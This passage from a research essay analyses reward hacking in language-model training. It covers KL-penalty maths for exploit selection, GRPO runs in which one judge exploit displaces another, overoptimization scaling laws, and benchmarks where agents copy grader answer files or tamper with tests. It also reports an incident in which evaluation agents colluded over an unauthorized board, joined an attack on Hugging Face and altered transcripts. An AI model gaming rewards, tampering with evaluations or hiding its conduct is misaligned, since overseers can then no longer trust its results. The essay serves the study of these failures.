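With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimum keeps the starting policy and tilts it exponentially by the reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes it. Let exploits A and B have starting probabilities p_A and p_B and earn rewards r_A and r_B. Dividing B's optimal probability by A's cancels the constant Z, and taking logarithms gives

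$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)}=\ln\frac{p_B}{p_A}+\frac{r_B-r_A}{\beta}.$$

Suppose exploit A has a code length of 5 bits under the starting policy and gets a reward of 0.6, while exploit B has a code length of 20 bits and gets 0.9. A starts out 2¹⁵, or 32,768, times as common as B (a natural logarithm of 10.4). B becomes more common than A when 0.3/β exceeds 10.4, which means β is below about 0.029. At β = 0.1, A is about 1,600 times as common as B. At β = 0.02, B is about 100 times as common as A.

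Each extra bit of code length carries a penalty of β ln 2 in units of reward. At the crossover the penalty is 0.02 per bit, so the total penalty for B's 15 extra bits equals the 0.3 of reward that B gains. As β shrinks, the penalty per bit approaches zero, and Dymetman notes that any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting policy.

In this example, the simple exploit comes first. If all other outputs earn nothing, A makes up half of the optimal policy's outputs once β falls to about 0.17, and B doesn't pass A until β reaches 0.029. But the order depends on the rewards. If B earned 3 instead of 0.9, it would take over at a β of about 0.21, when A made up less than a fifth of the outputs.

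A yes/no judge gives only two scores, but a reward model's score may have no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which studies training on human feedback, argues that a KL penalty does not protect against reward errors with heavy tails, where the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance that an output's score is too high by more than x is 1/x². Reaching an error of 1,000 then takes about 20 bits of KL divergence, and reaching an error of a million takes about 40. Moving from the smaller error to the larger raises the penalty by about 14β and the score by 999,000, so at any ordinary penalty weight β the optimum keeps moving towards rarer outputs. If the errors follow a bell curve, the number of bits grows with the square of the error, and the added penalty eventually exceeds the gain in score.

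The crossover also depends on what training maximizes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pull towards a single outcome to maximizing expected reward; the KL penalty only counteracts that pull. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Without a KL penalty, A and B would then settle at 40% and 60%, whatever their starting probabilities, as long as training found both.

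### What the search can reach

Training may never produce B. With 256 answers per step, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, A would at first appear on average eight times per step and B once every 4,096 steps. A run of 300 steps would have about a 7% chance of producing B, and rewarding a single copy would do little to make B more common. B would also tend to become rarer as A spread.

Best-of-n sampling has the same limit in a simpler form. It picks B whenever B is among the n answers, however small B's reward advantage. B becomes the more likely choice only when n reaches about 727,000.

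Data that contain an exploit can remove this obstacle. Before seeding, Lyu and colleagues' policy produced the 14 families of worthless answers so rarely that a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such answers per step. That is about 1/70 of the lowest exposure of any exploit that took hold first. In the main experiment with four of the judges, exploitation followed in none of the 112 combinations of run and pattern when seeded examples made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, in two of 112 at 1.2%, and in seven of 112 at 4.0%. This trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Lyu and colleagues also cite work by Khalifa and colleagues in which about 1% of the fine-tuning data were hacking examples and hacking reappeared during reinforcement learning. If a policy learned to produce B in 1% of its answers, B's code length would fall from 20 bits to less than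 7, and B would appear two or three times per step.

Reasoning can shorten an exploit's code without any such data, because the exploit's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every route that leads to it. Suppose an agent opens the scoring program in one run out of eight, and writes B in one out of 16 of those runs. B then has a probability of 1/128, or 7 bits, even if an agent that never opened the program would write it only once in a million attempts. Random sampling would need 8,192 times as many answers to make up that difference.

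A more capable model can therefore reach the crossover in two ways. It may sustain more training before it breaks down, and it may also start with a shorter code for the complicated exploit. In the second case, the exploit's text is as long as ever, but the exploit has become simple by the measure that matters for the search, which is the length of its code.

### When a second exploit takes over

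Lyu and colleagues observed such switches on a small scale. In four of their runs with two seeded exploits, the first to take hold was the exploit that the policy wrote more often, although the judge accepted the other more readily. In three of these four runs, the other exploit later took hold too and had replaced the first by step 300.

| First exploit | Judge's acceptance | Took hold at step | Later exploit | Judge's acceptance | Took hold at step |
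|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 61% | 60 | None | – | – |
| Claim of authority | 61% | 50 | Claim of proof | 90% | 70 |
| "{" | 69% | 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% | 50 |
| "{" | 69% | 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% | 170 |

The switch happened because GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group. At the start, the judge accepted about 22% of all answers, so both exploits did better than average. By the advantage formula for a group of eight, braces then had an average advantage of about 1.06 and "Thought process:" about 1.45, but the policy wrote braces four times as often. Once braces filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, the rate for braces. Braces then had no advantage on average, while "Thought process:" still had an advantage of about 0.34.

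The policy also has to keep producing the exploit until that point. In the run with no takeover, the policy had stopped producing the claim of proof, so it no longer mattered that the judge accepted that claim 90% of the time. Three other runs also had a later exploit, two from the main experiment and one in which the researchers had blocked a pattern. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first.

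These runs had no KL penalty. If we treat acceptance rates as rewards, the crossover formula puts "Thought process:" ahead of the brace in the faster of the two runs for any β below about 0.13. A stronger penalty might have kept the brace ahead, but nobody has tested this.

The takeovers show that more training can replace a policy's exploit rather than only strengthen it. They are weaker evidence that stronger optimizers prefer complexity. The later exploits had code lengths about 2 to 2.5 bits longer under the starting policy, but their texts weren't consistently longer. For example, "Thought process:" is longer than a brace, but the claim of proof is shorter than the claim of authority it displaced. All the exploits are one-line answers with no mathematics, so the experiment couldn't have shown a shift from crude exploits to intricate ones.

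### How much is lost

The best-known work on stronger optimization measured how much true reward a policy loses when it is optimized too hard. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimized against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and with constants a and b fitted to each method, the gold score followed

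$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the team could predict the gold score for other sizes.

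KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimization pressure. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* reports that reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n did for the same amount of optimization, and warns against comparing methods by KL alone. In its experiments, adding a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not change the gold score at a given KL distance.

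*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the curves to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

The effect of the amount of preference data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a law for it. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

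$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

The square root comes from choosing among many random draws. The largest of m draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 should therefore raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The law also implies that developers should increase K in step with ln M, because a larger K adds no gain and risks overoptimization.

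Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score across training-set sizes. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports very slow growth more strongly than the exact square root.

These curves can help a developer decide when to stop training, but they don't identify which flaw lowers the reward. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, each answer has its own independent reward, so there is no length, tone or other feature for a policy to exploit. In experiments, two policies could follow the same curve while one learned to pad its answers and the other to flatter the user.

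Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. This fits the idea that weak optimizers depend most on simple flaws, and suggests that this dependence weakens as the KL budget grows. But they examined only length, and the result doesn't show what stronger models relied on instead. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

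Theory about when a proxy can fail doesn't predict which failures an optimizer will exploit first, either. Skalse and colleagues define a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their theorem that essentially every imperfect proxy is hackable when the set of available policies is rich enough, whereas a small finite set can be safe. Stronger optimizers can reach more policies and so more of these reversed pairs, but the theorem doesn't rank the pairs by simplicity.

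### Agents that can look for shortcuts

Language models with tools have many more ways to exploit a flaw than a policy that writes one answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step jobs, such as searching server logs or building a data pipeline, that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one log search, an honest run took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 finished in two by listing the task folder and copying the answers from a file meant for the grader.

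DeepSeek-V3 used a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, but V3 was then trained mainly to imitate examples, while R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning. Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and shortcut use, though the two training pipelines differed in other ways, and V3's examples may have discouraged shortcuts.

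More capable models did not always use shortcuts more often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and used no shortcuts on the standard tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a similar success rate, 87.9%, but used shortcuts in 11.8% of cases.

Models also exploited shortcuts more often when the honest solution was harder. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that left the same shortcuts open, and the typical successful honest run grew from 12 tool calls to 23. The exploitation rate rose in all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thaman concludes that models exploit a flaw when doing so is simpler than solving the task. The harder versions also had tighter limits on time and memory, which could favour any shortcut that saves work.

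Newer models behave similarly. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Cheating can greatly inflate a model's measured ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The technology news site eWEEK (2026) reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

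### Learning what the evaluator checks

An agent that can predict what an evaluator will accept doesn't have to find exploits by luck. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how this ability develops. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward and a complete set as the gold standard. The incomplete tests had three known flaws, which let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the test run early, or change the test configuration.

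At intervals during training, the researchers showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models scored the replies. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the evaluator's verdict at step 47, and for explaining exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

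The model understood the evaluator before it hacked frequently, but not before its first hack. At step 40, for example, it returned the object that equals anything and described this as a valid solution. In its reasoning about a fixed set of hacks, it treated 82% as correct at step 40. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. The first exploits may therefore have been accidents that the reward reinforced, as most early exploits seemed to be in EleutherAI's experiments.

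After the same training, the hack rate rose with model size, from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The larger models were also better at explaining the flaws. Beigi and colleagues describe a threshold, but it is hard to locate one from three sizes, and larger models may also write the exploits more often before training begins. Small models can hack too if they already produce the exploits often enough. Lyu and colleagues' policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, yet it exploited several judges after fine-tuning had made the exploits common.

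Beigi and colleagues then made copies of the 14-billion-parameter model at step 180 and changed the reward to close two of the three flaws in each copy. Each copy switched to the flaw that remained open, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks 60 steps later. The final hack rates didn't follow program length. The copy that could still end the test run early, which takes about one line of code, had the lowest rate, 49%, compared with 61% for the copy that could still use the object that equals anything.

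In another copy, training on the complete tests reduced hacking from 40% to 3%. When the researchers restored the flawed tests, hacking rose above 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They attribute the faster return to the model still being able to reason about the evaluator. The hack's code length under the policy may also help explain it. A 3% hack rate corresponds to about 5 bits, so the policy was still producing plenty of exploits for the reward to reinforce.

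### An easy cheat left unused

In an unusual case in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation passed over a simple flaw despite a strong search. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score.

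Within hours the agents had found an easy way to cheat, but they assumed the scorer would check how they got their answers and disqualify any obtained in an unintended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the easy cheat would have worked. Instead, the agents spent days on elaborate schemes to deceive or tamper with the evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

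This is the clearest counterexample so far to the idea that stronger optimizers exhaust the simple flaws first. Its relevance to training is limited because no reward was updating these agents during the evaluation. They chose elaborate schemes based on what they expected the scorer to check, and if that check had existed, those schemes might have been the simplest that could work. An agent that plans this way optimizes against its own model of the proxy, and an error in that model can make it skip a simple flaw that is still open.

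Cooperation also changed which methods were easy to find. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Once one agent posts a method, the others can use it after reading a message, even if it took a long time to discover. The method's code length for those agents drops abruptly, although no model's weights have changed.

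METR's account has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, missed a small fraction of the activity, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

### Are these exploits simple?

Copying an answer file is simple by most ordinary standards. It has a short description, takes two tool calls, and requires no understanding of the logs. The object that compares equal to anything takes only a few lines of code. The schemes in the OpenAI evaluation are hard to call short in the same sense, because they needed days of work by hundreds of agents.

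Code length gives a more consistent comparison, at least for exploits as a group. DeepSeek-V3's exploit rate of 0.6% corresponds to 7.4 bits and R1-Zero's rate of 13.9% to 2.8 bits, so exploits are 4.5 bits "simpler" for R1-Zero. But if reinforcement learning made exploits common, their short code is a result of optimization and can't explain why optimization found them. A fair test would have to measure code lengths before training.

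Researchers haven't measured any of these exploits by frequency, linearity or kernel eigenvalue, and it isn't clear how they could do so for a sequence of tool calls. Thaman's explanation also uses simplicity in a different sense from the original conjecture. It compares an exploit with the honest solution, which helps to predict whether a model will cheat. The conjecture is about how simple exploits are relative to one another, so it would have to predict which exploit the model will use.

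In Thaman's data, models that seldom exploited anything most often did so by reading information that had been left accessible, while o3 and R1-Zero mostly skipped required steps or tampered with the evaluation. This looks like a move towards more involved exploits, but an exploit rate of 0.6% represents only a couple of episodes per model, too few to establish a pattern.

### Exploits that nobody notices

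Known exploits are probably simpler than exploits overall, because simple ones are easier to catch. Someone reading a few transcripts will immediately notice a response that is just a single brace, but may accept a plausible report with invented figures. Suppose a policy uses simple and complex exploits equally often, and reviewers catch 90% of the simple ones and 30% of the complex ones. Three quarters of the recorded exploits will then be simple. If complex exploits also take longer to detect, they will seem to appear later even if the policy learned both kinds at once.

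Automated detectors have a similar bias because they look for patterns that someone has already described. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit only if it belonged to one of their 14 families, and they note that larger policies may find others. Thaman used rules to detect exploits and found that closing common shortcuts reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. Those rules might have missed new exploits that replaced the old ones, and Thaman treats all the rates as lower bounds.

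Comparing the proxy with an independent measure of success is less vulnerable to this problem. Beigi and colleagues' complete tests could flag a program that passed the incomplete tests without solving the task, whatever trick it used. However, the model could practise exploiting only the flaws in that set of tests, and the researchers studied the three flaws they knew about.

Patching and selective publication can instead leave elaborate exploits overrepresented in published work. Developers fix crude flaws early, often without reporting them, and elaborate exploits attract more attention than simple ones. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution that published cases of frontier models exploiting evaluations are examples from particular tasks and set-ups, not estimates of how common such behaviour is. The progression that Wang, Tian and colleagues describe,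 from exploiting surface traits to tampering with tests, could therefore partly reflect what developers had already fixed and what researchers chose to report.

A decline in visible exploits would also be hard to interpret. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because those models could have learned to evade detection. In the July incident, agents altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, although the changes it found were all small.
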